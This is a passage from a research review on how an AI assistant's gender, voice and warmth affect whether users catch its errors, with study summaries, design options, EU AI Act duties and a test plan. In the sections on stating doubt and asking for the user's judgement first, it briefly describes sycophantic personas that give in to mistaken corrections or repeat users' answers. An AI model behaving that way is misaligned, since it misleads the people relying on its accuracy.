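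This figure understates the problem, because 60 of the 191 papers were not about agent gender. About 43 of the 51 papers that the reviewers kept varied gender. So roughly 54 of the 97 papers that varied an agent's gender, or 56%, didn't measure whether the manipulation worked.

This omission can hide a real effect. Suppose the contract assistant appears only as text, with the name "Emma" or "Marcus" in small letters above the summary, and that people who notice Emma's name catch 70% of errors while everyone else catches 60%. If everybody notices the name, researchers who show each person one error need about 350 people per persona to detect the difference reliably. If only 40% notice it, the difference between personas shrinks to four percentage points. A study of the same size would detect that difference about one time in five, and detecting it reliably would take about 2,300 people per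 persona. The researchers who ran the smaller study would probably report that gender made no difference, although most of their participants never noticed the name.

Poor measurement can also make gender seem to matter when it doesn't. Participants in Mahmood and Huang's shopping experiment found the feminine voice more humanlike than the masculine one. If they had caught more errors with one of these voices, either gender or humanlikeness could have been the cause, and researchers who hadn't measured how participants perceived the voices would have credited gender. Participants' ratings of the gender of the voice meant to be ambiguous also varied about three times as much as their ratings of the other two, so people in the same condition did not all perceive the same persona.

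Even a successful check that participants perceived the intended gender can mislead. Perugia and Lisy (2023), in *Robot's Gendering Trouble*, describe an experiment in which people rated two robots from 1 (masculine) to 7 (feminine). The robot designed to seem female averaged 6.07, and the one designed to seem male averaged 5.50. The check counted as a success because the difference was statistically significant, but participants rated both robots as feminine on average. In another experiment they reviewed, 73% of participants misjudged the gender of a robot with a dampened female voice. If those people took it for male, any effect of seeming female would have appeared at about a quarter of its true size.

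Asking about gender can prompt people to assign a gender they would not otherwise have thought of. It is safer to ask after they have finished checking the work, and to let them answer "none". Many researchers use a single scale from masculine to feminine, on which a middle answer could mean "neither" or "both".

### What the robot studies found

Perugia and Lisy reviewed 35 papers from 2005 to 2021, with 3,902 participants in total. Each paper compared versions of the same humanoid robot with different gender cues, most often a voice or a name. The robot's gender had an overall effect on 22 of the papers' 132 outcome measures (17%). The table shows how many papers reported the main findings.

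| Finding | Papers |
|---|---|
| Female robot seemed better suited to stereotypically female tasks | 3 |
| Male robot seemed better suited to stereotypically male tasks | 1 |
| Female robot seemed more communal | 2 |
| Male robot seemed more agentic | 1 |
| People trusted the female robot more | 2 |
| People trusted the female robot less | 1 |
| People donated more money to the female robot | 2 |
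| Any overall effect on competence, likeability or acceptance | 0 |

The last row covers 33 separate measures. On this evidence, a robot's gender affects what people think it is suited to do, but has no consistent effect on how capable they think it is. Three papers account for most of the findings about stereotypes, and their participants saw only pictures of a robot. People who have seen only a picture may rely on stereotypes more than people who have watched the robot work.

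Counting significant results is a crude method, however. The papers averaged about 111 participants, or roughly 55 for each gender of robot, which is only enough to reliably detect differences of about half a standard deviation or more. Finding no significant effect on 33 measures is good evidence against a large effect on competence or liking, but not against a small one. Even if gender had no effect, six or seven of the 132 tests would be expected to be significant by chance, so some of the 22 significant results are probably false positives.

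On 32 measures, the effect of the robot's gender also depended on another factor. In half of these cases, that factor was the participant's own gender. Eight of those 16 results favoured a robot of the participant's gender and eight favoured a robot of the other gender, so they do not support the idea that people generally respond better to a machine of their own gender.

In a 2006 experiment by Aaron Powers and Sara Kiesler, a robot's apparent gender and age interacted to affect whether people were willing to follow its health advice. Every participant was willing to follow advice from a childlike male robot, but only half would follow an adultlike female one. For the other two robots, an adultlike male and a childlike female, the figure was 91%. This gap is far larger than in most later work. Goodman's study of medical advice, for example, found almost no difference between male and female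 voices. But Powers and Kiesler had only 98 participants and measured what people said they would do. Perugia and Lisy also list the experiment among those in which the gender cues only partly worked.

### Ratings and behaviour

What people say about a machine is often a poor guide to what they do with it. A 2007 meta-analysis by Nick Yee, Jeremy Bailenson and Kathryn Rickertsen pooled the results of many studies on interfaces with humanlike faces. It found that the faces affected people's questionnaire answers more than their behaviour.

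*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) is a newer and larger synthesis. It covers 162 studies in which people dealt with either an artificial agent or a human who performed equally well. The table gives some of the average differences, in standard deviations. A negative number means that people showed less of the response to the agent than to the human.

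| Response | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived competence | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 |
| Perceived likeability | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 |
| Responsibility assigned to the partner | −0.51 | −0.72 to −0.30 |
| Trust, as people reported it | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 |
| Trust, as their behaviour showed it | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |
| Alignment with the partner, including taking advice | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.09 |
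| Participants' task performance | 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.12 |
| Helping, sharing and similar behaviour | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |

People thought the agents were less competent than equally good humans, but relied on them about as much. The last row is an important exception. People shared less with a machine than with a human, much as participants in the Prisoner's Dilemma exploited AI partners more than human ones, so behaviour can change a great deal when the partner's own interests are at stake. People seem to treat a machine as useful without thinking that they owe it anything.

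Zhou and colleagues did not compare feminine-coded agents with masculine-coded ones, so their results are only indirect evidence about personas. Still, if a gap of nearly half a standard deviation in perceived competence leaves reliance unchanged, the smaller gap between Emma and Marcus is unlikely to change it much. Experiments on personas also suggest that people can perceive assistants differently without relying on them differently. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues found that a humanlike voice seemed more trustworthy but did not clearly change people's diagnoses. Feminine assistants lost credibility on masculine tasks in Videira and DeAndrea's study, but a female AI had as much influence as a male one in the 2026 experiments on decisions.

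The results for behavioural trust call for caution because they varied more between studies than chance would explain, so an average near zero could result from opposite effects cancelling out. Users could also rely equally on two personas while catching more of one's mistakes.

The synthesis also suggests that imagined scenarios exaggerate differences. When participants only read about an interaction and imagined being in it, they rated agents 0.71 standard deviations lower than humans on qualities such as empathy and attentiveness to customers. When participants actually interacted, the difference disappeared. Several experiments on gendered machines, including those with the burrito-recommending robot and the robot helper called Erica or Eric, asked people to imagine the situation, so their effects may be smaller in real use.

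### Do users give a gender to a system with no voice or face?

Whether people see ChatGPT as male depends heavily on which answers researchers offer them. *ChatGPT Is More Likely to Be Perceived as Male Than Female* (Wong and Kim, 2023) reports five studies with 1,552 people. In one, participants watched a short video of ChatGPT being used and had to choose between "male" and "female", and 75% chose male. In another, participants could also choose "neutral", and 93% did, while 7% chose male and nobody chose female.

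Wong and Kim also asked 400 people to give ChatGPT a human first name, and did not mention gender until afterwards. Of these, 275 chose a name they considered male, 66 chose one they considered female and 59 chose one they considered neither. The most popular name was Chad, followed by Bob. Chad sounds like "chat", but the male majority hardly changed when the researchers removed every name beginning with "Ch".

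The tendency to see ChatGPT as male reversed when people watched it comfort a user instead of summarising text. Only 31% leaned towards male, on a scale with no neutral point. The male default is therefore real but weak, and one example of a different task can reverse it.

Something similar holds for newer models. In *A Cracked Mirror* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026), 1,060 US adults had short text conversations with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5. The researchers instructed the model to come across as anything from "very masculine" to "very feminine", and participants rated it from 0 (very masculine) to 6 (very feminine). When the instruction was "neither masculine nor feminine", the average rating was 2.73, slightly on the masculine side of the midpoint of 3. Ratings generally followed the instructions, but at the extremes participants found the models less masculine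 or feminine than instructed.

Models with masculine instructions also seemed more masculine when they talked about sport than when they talked about relationships. One participant placed a "very feminine" model on the masculine side because its knowledge of mixed martial arts reminded them of the men in their family.

In these conversations, models told to seem feminine wrote longer replies, with interjections such as "aww" and endearments such as "sweetie", while those told to seem masculine were short and direct. An instruction to seem feminine therefore also makes a model warmer and wordier. If users then checked its work less, the cause could be its perceived gender, its warmth or the length of its replies. Changing only a name or pronoun in the text would isolate gender better.

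Users make the same connection between gender and tone even when the model's instructions don't prompt it. For *Beyond or within the binary?*, Lai and Tang (2026) interviewed 12 young people in China who used AI chatbots daily. They tended to hear a logical or lecturing tone as masculine and a patient, comforting one as feminine. One compared DeepSeek, which he valued for structured outlines, to a "science/engineering guy", and Kimi, which he thought better at polishing prose, to a "liberal arts girl". Twelve interviews can't show how common such impressions are, and the interviewers raised the subject of gender themselves.

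In some languages, grammar can signal a chatbot's gender. For *Designing Around Stigma*, Shahnawaz, Shafique and colleagues (2026) built a WhatsApp chatbot on menstrual health for young women in Pakistan. They gave it no instructions about gender, but Urdu verbs can mark the speaker's gender. Writing to one user in Roman Urdu (Urdu in the Latin alphabet), the chatbot used "karungi", the form of "I will do" that a woman would use. The user had hesitated to ask personal questions because she didn't know whether she was talking to a male or a female, and she felt at ease once she saw the word. Others among the 13 users called the chatbot a "machine" or a "robot".

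The same woman checked one of the chatbot's answers on Google, found that it matched, and concluded from that single check that the rest would be correct too. This is not evidence that the feminine verb caused her trust, because every user had the same chatbot, with no masculine or neutral version for comparison.

Japanese has different words for "I", several of which suggest the speaker's gender. *Silver-Tongued and Sundry* (2024) reports that changing only this word changed the gender people perceived in ChatGPT. Even *watashi*, which anyone can use, made ChatGPT seem somewhat feminine, perhaps because the word is polite. Translating a neutral English persona into Japanese may therefore make it gendered.

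Whether an agent has a gender may matter more than which gender it has. In *How Social Cues Influence the Perception of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Brünker, Hofeditz and Lekscha (2025) analysed results from 179 people who did a work task with a female, male or non-gendered agent. Gender cues made the agent seem more likeable and competent, but the female and male versions did not differ on either measure. As in most of this research, the outcomes were participants' ratings.

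### What the experiments leave out

Most of the experiments took place in a single session, so they probably exaggerate the effect of any name or voice that people stop noticing after a few weeks. Heyselaar did not reproduce the politeness effect on desktop computers, which suggests that social responses can fade this way. But first impressions can also last. In a repeated-session study cited by Perugia and Lisy, people judged a robot's warmth and competence within two minutes and did not revise their view. Short experiments could also miss effects that build up slowly. A manager who has received pleasant and mostly correct summaries from Emma for a year may check them less than anyone does in a first session.

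Expert users are rare in this research. Young adults, probably students, made up the samples in 60% of the papers that Perugia and Lisy reviewed. People who know little about a task have to judge an adviser by how it comes across, so these studies probably overstate how much a persona would sway an experienced contracts lawyer. The lawyer could still miss errors for other reasons. The human resources and finance managers in the "AI employee" experiment worked in the relevant fields and missed most of the planted errors whichever label they saw.

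Few participants had to approve anything that mattered. Wrong answers in the quiz with the warm chatbot had almost no consequences, and no real patient depended on the diagnoses. People would presumably check a large payment more carefully, so the experiments may overstate over-reliance. But participants also know that researchers are watching, and they usually have nothing else to do. An employee who approves dozens of an agent's actions between meetings may check each one less closely than a study participant would, in which case the experiments understate over-reliance.

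An assistant can easily avoid giving itself a gender in English, since "I will do it" is the same for every speaker. Research in English therefore probably underestimates how often users of text-based assistants see gender cues, but it may not underestimate how strongly they react. Urdu speakers see gendered verbs in every conversation and may pay them little attention unless the topic makes gender important, as menstrual health did.

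The experiments also use systems that are wrong far more often than a company would tolerate in an agent that sends emails or makes payments. The advice was wrong in a quarter of the used-car cases and half of the quiz questions. Researchers have a practical reason to use such high error rates, because if an agent made a mistake in 2% of its actions, a participant would have to review 50 actions, on average, to encounter one error.

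Frequent errors keep people alert, so these studies probably overstate how many mistakes users would catch in practice. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people searching cluttered images miss far more targets when targets are rare. How rarer errors would change the effect of a persona is less clear. If users have stopped checking because the agent is nearly always right, they will miss errors from both Emma and Marcus, and the difference between the two will shrink. But users who seldom see a mistake also have little chance to learn that a confident manner doesn't indicate accuracy, so Marcus could keep an undeserved advantage for longer.

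## Which persona choices help people notice and challenge an AI's errors?

No good evidence shows that any choice of voice, face or gender helps people notice and challenge an AI's errors. Having the AI state its doubts and asking users for their own judgement before they see the AI's have both helped in experiments. These measures change what users read or do more than they change the persona.

| Option | Main kind of evidence | Result so far |
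|---|---|---|
| Gender-ambiguous voice | Ratings and drawings | Weakens the impression of gender, but people usually like it less |
| Gender-neutral face | Ratings | No clear difference |
| Choice of voice | Design case study | Effect on checking unknown |
| Machine-like voice or description | Ratings, and some tests of following advice | Mixed |
| "Tool" label | Error detection | No difference from "employee" on average |
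| Named responsible person | General research on accountability | Promising under narrow conditions |
| Stated doubt | Accuracy with an AI that is sometimes wrong | Helped in one experiment |
| User's judgement first | Reliance on wrong advice | Helped as part of a group of measures, but people disliked it |

### Gender-ambiguous voices and neutral faces

Most listeners assign a gender to a gender-ambiguous voice, even though such voices are meant to keep people from applying gender stereotypes. In *Gender Ambiguity in Voice-Based Assistants*, Mooshammer and Etzrodt (2022) had German speakers listen to an assistant called Kim give a short fact about aeroplanes, penguins or love. They made male, female and ambiguous versions of Kim by shifting the pitch and resonance of a single synthetic voice.

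Of the 113 people who rated the ambiguous version, 46% placed it on the male side of a five-point scale and 34% on the female side. The other 20% chose the midpoint, which also covered people who couldn't judge. These impressions were weak, though, since about a quarter of listeners chose either end of the scale, compared with about 90% for the gendered voices.

People who thought the topic was feminine were more likely to hear the ambiguous voice as female. But the randomly assigned topic had no significant effect on which gender people heard. Hearing the voice as female may therefore have made the topic seem feminine, rather than the other way round.

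De Cet (2026), in *Robot Voices Matter More Than You Think*, found a similar partial effect by asking 180 people to listen to a robot's voice and draw the robot. People who heard a feminine or masculine voice drew only robots of that gender. The ambiguous voice mostly led to neutral or mixed drawings, but several people still imagined a male robot when that voice belonged to a tour guide, a job chosen because it seemed gender-neutral.

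However, people tend not to enjoy gender-ambiguous voices. In another of De Cet's studies, 74 women, 74 men and 74 nonbinary people rated six of these voices, and most scored lower for trust, comfort and appeal than a masculine and a feminine voice did. Nonbinary listeners gave the lowest ratings, although designers often present such voices as the inclusive option. Lower trust would help oversight only if it made people doubt wrong answers more than right ones, which voice ratings can't show.

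The evidence on behaviour is limited. Mahmood and Huang's shopping experiment included a gender-ambiguous voice, but participants caught nearly all the errors whichever voice they heard. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment by Bazazi and colleagues, a "no gender" label changed how often people cooperated with an AI, but participants had no errors to find.

Neutral faces may help even less. In *The design of neutrality*, Reina, Guidi and Parlangeli (2026) showed 359 people three masculine, three feminine and three neutral computer-generated faces. The gender of the face alone made no significant difference to how likeable, assertive or caring it seemed, so there was no stereotype for a neutral face to remove. Reina and colleagues recommend varied faces that users can customise, rather than a single neutral one. However, their participants only judged pictures and received no advice.

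### Letting users choose a voice

Letting users choose an assistant's voice gives them some control and means that the company no longer decides its gender. But it can lead people to choose by gender. Brennan and Cheong (2026), in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, describe a team that gave a male voice to an AI agent for running events. A faculty member then asked whether the team could also offer a female voice. Brennan and Cheong warn that if the two versions behave identically, the choice risks becoming "a referendum on gender". For example, an organiser might follow stereotypes by picking the male voice for a finance meeting and the female voice for a wellbeing session.

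The team's alternative was to design a second character with its own personality. The risk with this approach is different: designers may build the stereotype into the female character's behaviour by making it warmer and more deferential.

Separate menus for style and voice would avoid some of this. Users could choose how brief or chatty the assistant is, then pick any voice, as Alexa+ already allows. The company could also ask new users to choose a voice instead of setting a default. But it should not let users turn off warnings about doubtful answers as a style setting, since people often prefer an AI that agrees with them.

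There is no good reason to give all users a persona of the same gender in the hope that they will challenge it more. Reina and colleagues cite an experiment by Ye and colleagues in which people penalised male robots more severely than female ones for a failure in a simulated shop. These participants were reacting to a failure they had noticed. People might likewise complain more about Marcus's mistakes than Emma's once they notice them, but a manager who never opens the contract won't notice either persona's mistakes.

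### Sounding like a machine, or being called a tool

A machine-like persona might weaken habits people carry over from dealing with colleagues. How the AI is described may matter more here than its gender. *Ethics, Gender, and Metaphor*, a master's thesis (Jung, 2022), tested chatbot profiles that combined gender cues with a metaphor describing the chatbot. The metaphor changed how warm and competent the chatbot seemed, while gender changed only how warm it seemed. These were first impressions of a profile, so they don't show whether people would check the chatbot's recommendations.

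De Cet describes an experiment by Becker and colleagues that comes closer to measuring over-reliance. People complied more with a robot that had a natural voice than with one that had a mechanical voice, even when the advice was wrong. They didn't report trusting the natural voice more, so a survey about trust wouldn't have shown the effect.

Other experiments conflict with this. A humanlike voice made no clear difference to people's diagnoses in the study by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, and participants in Georgia Tech's moral-judgement experiment followed a robotic voice more than a humanlike one. A mechanical voice would make a product less pleasant to use and might not help people notice or challenge the AI's errors.

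The "AI employee" experiment tested the label "tool" more directly, and the label made no difference on average to how many errors managers found. Calling a product a tool is easy and may avoid some confusion about who is responsible, but on this evidence it won't make most people check better. The label can also mislead users about an agent that sends emails and spends money, because most people don't expect a tool to act while they are away.

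### A named person for each agent

A company could display the name of the person who must check each agent's work. This might stop people from blaming the agent for mistakes. Research on accountability suggests that displaying the name would help most if that person knew in advance that somebody would ask how they had checked the work.

A persona's name alone is not enough to make people notice and challenge an AI's errors. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight must be deliberate, which means that an organisation must assign people to it and train them. Overseers also need enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to act on it. Otherwise they have responsibility without the power to prevent harm, which creates only an illusion of human control.

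For the contract assistant, the named manager would need access to the contract, paid time to read the important clauses and authority to reject the summary. Everyone else may stop checking because they assume the manager has done it. Gaube and colleagues offer a framework rather than an experiment, so their paper doesn't show how many more errors a named person would catch.

### Stating doubt and inviting correction

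An assistant can be courteous and still tell users where it might be wrong. Emma's general offer to fix anything that looks off leaves the manager to find the problem. A more useful message would be, "I read the notice period as 30 days, but clause 14 may change that. Please check it." The manager then knows where to look and finds it less awkward to object.

In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less and answered more questions correctly. The improvement seemed to come from people accepting fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. If first-person wording does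 work better, that is a small reason not to remove the persona altogether.

When an AI marks statements as doubtful, it helps people find errors only if the marked statements tend to be the wrong ones. Suppose a long summary has 100 statements, of which 10 are wrong, and checking a wrong statement always reveals the error. A manager who checks half the statements at random finds five errors on average. If the AI marks 20 statements as doubtful, and the manager checks all of those but only one in ten of the other 80, the number of errors found depends mainly on how many of the marked statements are wrong.

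| AI's warnings | Statements checked | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 5.0 |
| 20, covering 6 of the 10 errors | 28 | 6.4 |
| 20, placed at random | 28 | 2.8 |

Good warnings save the manager almost half the work and help them catch more errors. Random warnings make the manager miss errors they would otherwise have found, because unmarked statements seem safe. If an assistant adds the same polite caveat to everything, the caveat doesn't show users what to check, and they will probably learn to skip it.

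Users may also take the same warning more or less seriously depending on whether it comes from Emma or Marcus, just as people responded differently to a tentative tone from women and from men. A developer could reduce this risk by putting the warning beside the doubtful figure instead of having the persona say it.

A persona that gives in whenever a user objects, like Naveed and Fain's strongly sycophantic one, will accept mistaken corrections. It would be better for the assistant to go back to the contract and quote the clause.

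### Asking for the user's judgement first

People who have already formed a view can compare it with the AI's answer. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of making people think before they accept advice: asking them to decide first, making them wait, and showing the advice only on request. Together, these reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

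Committing to an answer first doesn't stop people from deferring. Participants in the diagnosis experiment also answered first, but often switched when the AI disagreed. The software should also hide the user's answer from the AI until the AI has answered, because a sycophantic model may otherwise repeat it.

In the contract example, the manager could read the termination clause and type in the notice period before the summary appears. The software would then compare 90 with 30 and highlight the difference, whether Emma or Marcus presented the summary. Checking every fact this way would mean doing the whole job by hand, so a company would have to limit it to the few details where a mistake would be expensive.

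### How persona changes compare with changes to content and workflow

The largest gain estimated in the "AI employee" experiment was seven points, and that estimate is uncertain. Even if a persona choice reliably produced that gain, managers would still miss more than half of the errors.

A second reader could do more. If one person finds 41% of the errors, the average in that experiment, and an independent colleague finds 41% of those that remain, together they find 0.41 + 0.59 × 0.41 = 65%. Even if the colleague found only 20% of the remaining errors, the total would be 53%, a gain of 12 points. This would roughly double the reviewing time, so a company might use a second reader only for important documents.

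Changing the content can make each check easier. A summary could show the exact words of the termination clause next to the notice period, so the manager can compare them at a glance. By contrast, adding more of the AI's own reasoning seemed to make people in the used-car experiment less likely to override wrong advice.

Some errors are easier to notice across many documents. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which someone looks for patterns and changes the system. One manager may catch a wrong notice period in a summary and correct it without telling anyone. A colleague who samples a month of summaries could discover that the assistant often misses amendments at the end of contracts, and have the developer fix the problem.

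These measures can also fail. A second reader may skim a document because the first has already approved it, and people may enter a figure from the summary when they were supposed to find it in the contract themselves. But a company can check whether someone opened the contract or corrected a figure, while it has no comparable way to check whether a friendlier voice made them think harder.

### The case for keeping warm or gendered personas

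Users' comfort sometimes matters more than whether they check an AI's answers. For example, a feminine verb reassured one user of the menstrual-health chatbot in Pakistan, and a health service can't help people who are too embarrassed to use it. Some people also rely on a spoken assistant because they can't see a screen or find reading difficult, and they may have to listen to its voice for hours a day. De Cet found that listeners generally preferred gendered voices, which is a reason to let these users keep one.

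People don't always prefer a feminine voice. Reina and colleagues cite research in which people were more likely to share personal information with male-voiced robots. Comfort is therefore a better reason to let users choose a voice than to set any particular default.

However, most of these benefits arise while people are asking questions or sharing information. A company could keep a warm voice for the conversation and show anything that needs approval as plain text, with its source but no name or face. The approval screen would have to work with a screen reader, or it would exclude some of the people who need the voice most. Users may also find the change of manner abrupt, and the arrangement needs testing before anyone relies on it.

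Training a model for warmth can make it less accurate. Brennan and Cheong point out that a company that makes its female-presenting agent warmer than its other agents may also make it less reliable. Anyone who keeps a warm persona should therefore measure the model's errors with and without it.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems, or put their name on them, to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, to disregard or reverse that output, and to stop the system safely.

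These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law passed in July 2026, applies Article 14 from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of certain regulated products. Most systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

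The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring among the high-risk uses. Article 14 would probably apply to an assistant that a company used to rank job applicants, but not to the same assistant if the company used it only to summarise supplier contracts.

Article 14 requires "appropriate human-machine interface tools" but does not mention voices, names, gender, warmth or job titles. A regulator could argue that a persona is part of the interface, and that a persona that discourages checking prevents effective oversight. A provider could answer that the law requires awareness of over-reliance, which a warning notice would provide, and sets no minimum share of errors that people must catch. But awareness may do little to prevent over-reliance, since the participants in Nass, Moon and Green's experiment applied gender stereotypes that they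 openly rejected.

It is also unclear who would be responsible if a provider sold a plainly labelled contract tool and the customer renamed it "Marcus, senior contracts adviser". *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, concludes that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. Technical standards might settle some of this, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, on quality management, with the others still in development.

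### A test that a developer could run

A developer can test a persona by showing everyone the same AI output, with planted errors, and changing only the character that presents it. The personas should not write their own text. Brennan and Cheong built seventeen characters on one model and found that all answered questions of fact correctly, but some volunteered more information than others. Only one, an advanced physics student, mentioned without prompting that computers don't calculate 0.1 + 0.2 as exactly 0.3. If users caught more errors with that character, the extra information could be the reason.

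The test could give people contract summaries containing errors, such as 30 days instead of 90, along with the full contracts. A pilot should confirm that people catch about half the errors, so that a persona could either raise or lower that rate. The eight personas would cover every combination of two genders, two ranks (junior assistant and senior adviser) and two manners (warm and neutral). The warm and neutral versions would differ only in the wording of the greeting and closing line, which would be the same length in both. Another group would see the summaries with no persona.

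The developer must also check how people perceive each persona. In *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* (2026), listeners could tell introverted and extroverted versions of a female voice apart, but not those of a male voice. The introverted male voice also had a noticeable Southern US accent. If the researchers had then tested whether personality affects error detection, they could have learned nothing from a null result with the male voice, because listeners had not heard the personality difference. Mooshammer and Etzrodt's method of making male and female versions from one voice keeps the accent the same. Using several such pairs would guard against a result that depends on one unusual voice.

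After the task, participants would rate the persona's gender, rank, warmth and competence, with "none" as a possible answer for gender.

The main measure would be the share of planted errors people catch, alongside the share of correct statements they wrongly flag. The software should also record whether people open the contract, and whether they tell the assistant about an error or silently correct it.

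A separate test, without human users, would show whether the persona changes the model's behavior. The developer would let the model write freely under each persona and count its errors. Following Brennan and Cheong's proposal, the developer would also have a simulated user push back on correct answers and compare the results with those from a calm version of the same conversation.

Sample size is where small studies usually fail. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 44% to 37%, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

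(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.44 × 0.56 + 0.37 × 0.63) ÷ 0.07² ≈ 770 independent judgements.

This means 770 people if each person judges one error. If each person judges m errors, the usual correction multiplies 770 by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ measures how similar one person's judgements are. The table uses an assumed ρ of 0.2.

| Planted errors per person | Judgements per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|
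| 1 | 770 | 770 |
| 5 | 1,386 | 277 |
| 10 | 2,156 | 216 |
| 20 | 3,696 | 185 |

Giving each person more errors to judge soon stops helping. The study would still need at least 770 × 0.2 = 154 people per group, and tired participants may start to skim.

If each person saw ten errors, testing the eight personas would take about 432 people, or 54 per persona. That is enough because everyone counts towards all three comparisons, with half seeing a feminine-coded persona, half a senior one and half a warm one. The group with no persona would add about 216 people. Testing whether gender matters more for a senior adviser than for a junior assistant would take a much larger study. Detecting a seven-point difference between those two gender gaps would require roughly 1,730 people, about four times the original 432.

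A result of "no difference" would not rule out a true gap of four or five points, because with this sample the 95% interval would extend about five points either side of the estimate. Halving that margin would again require four times as many people.
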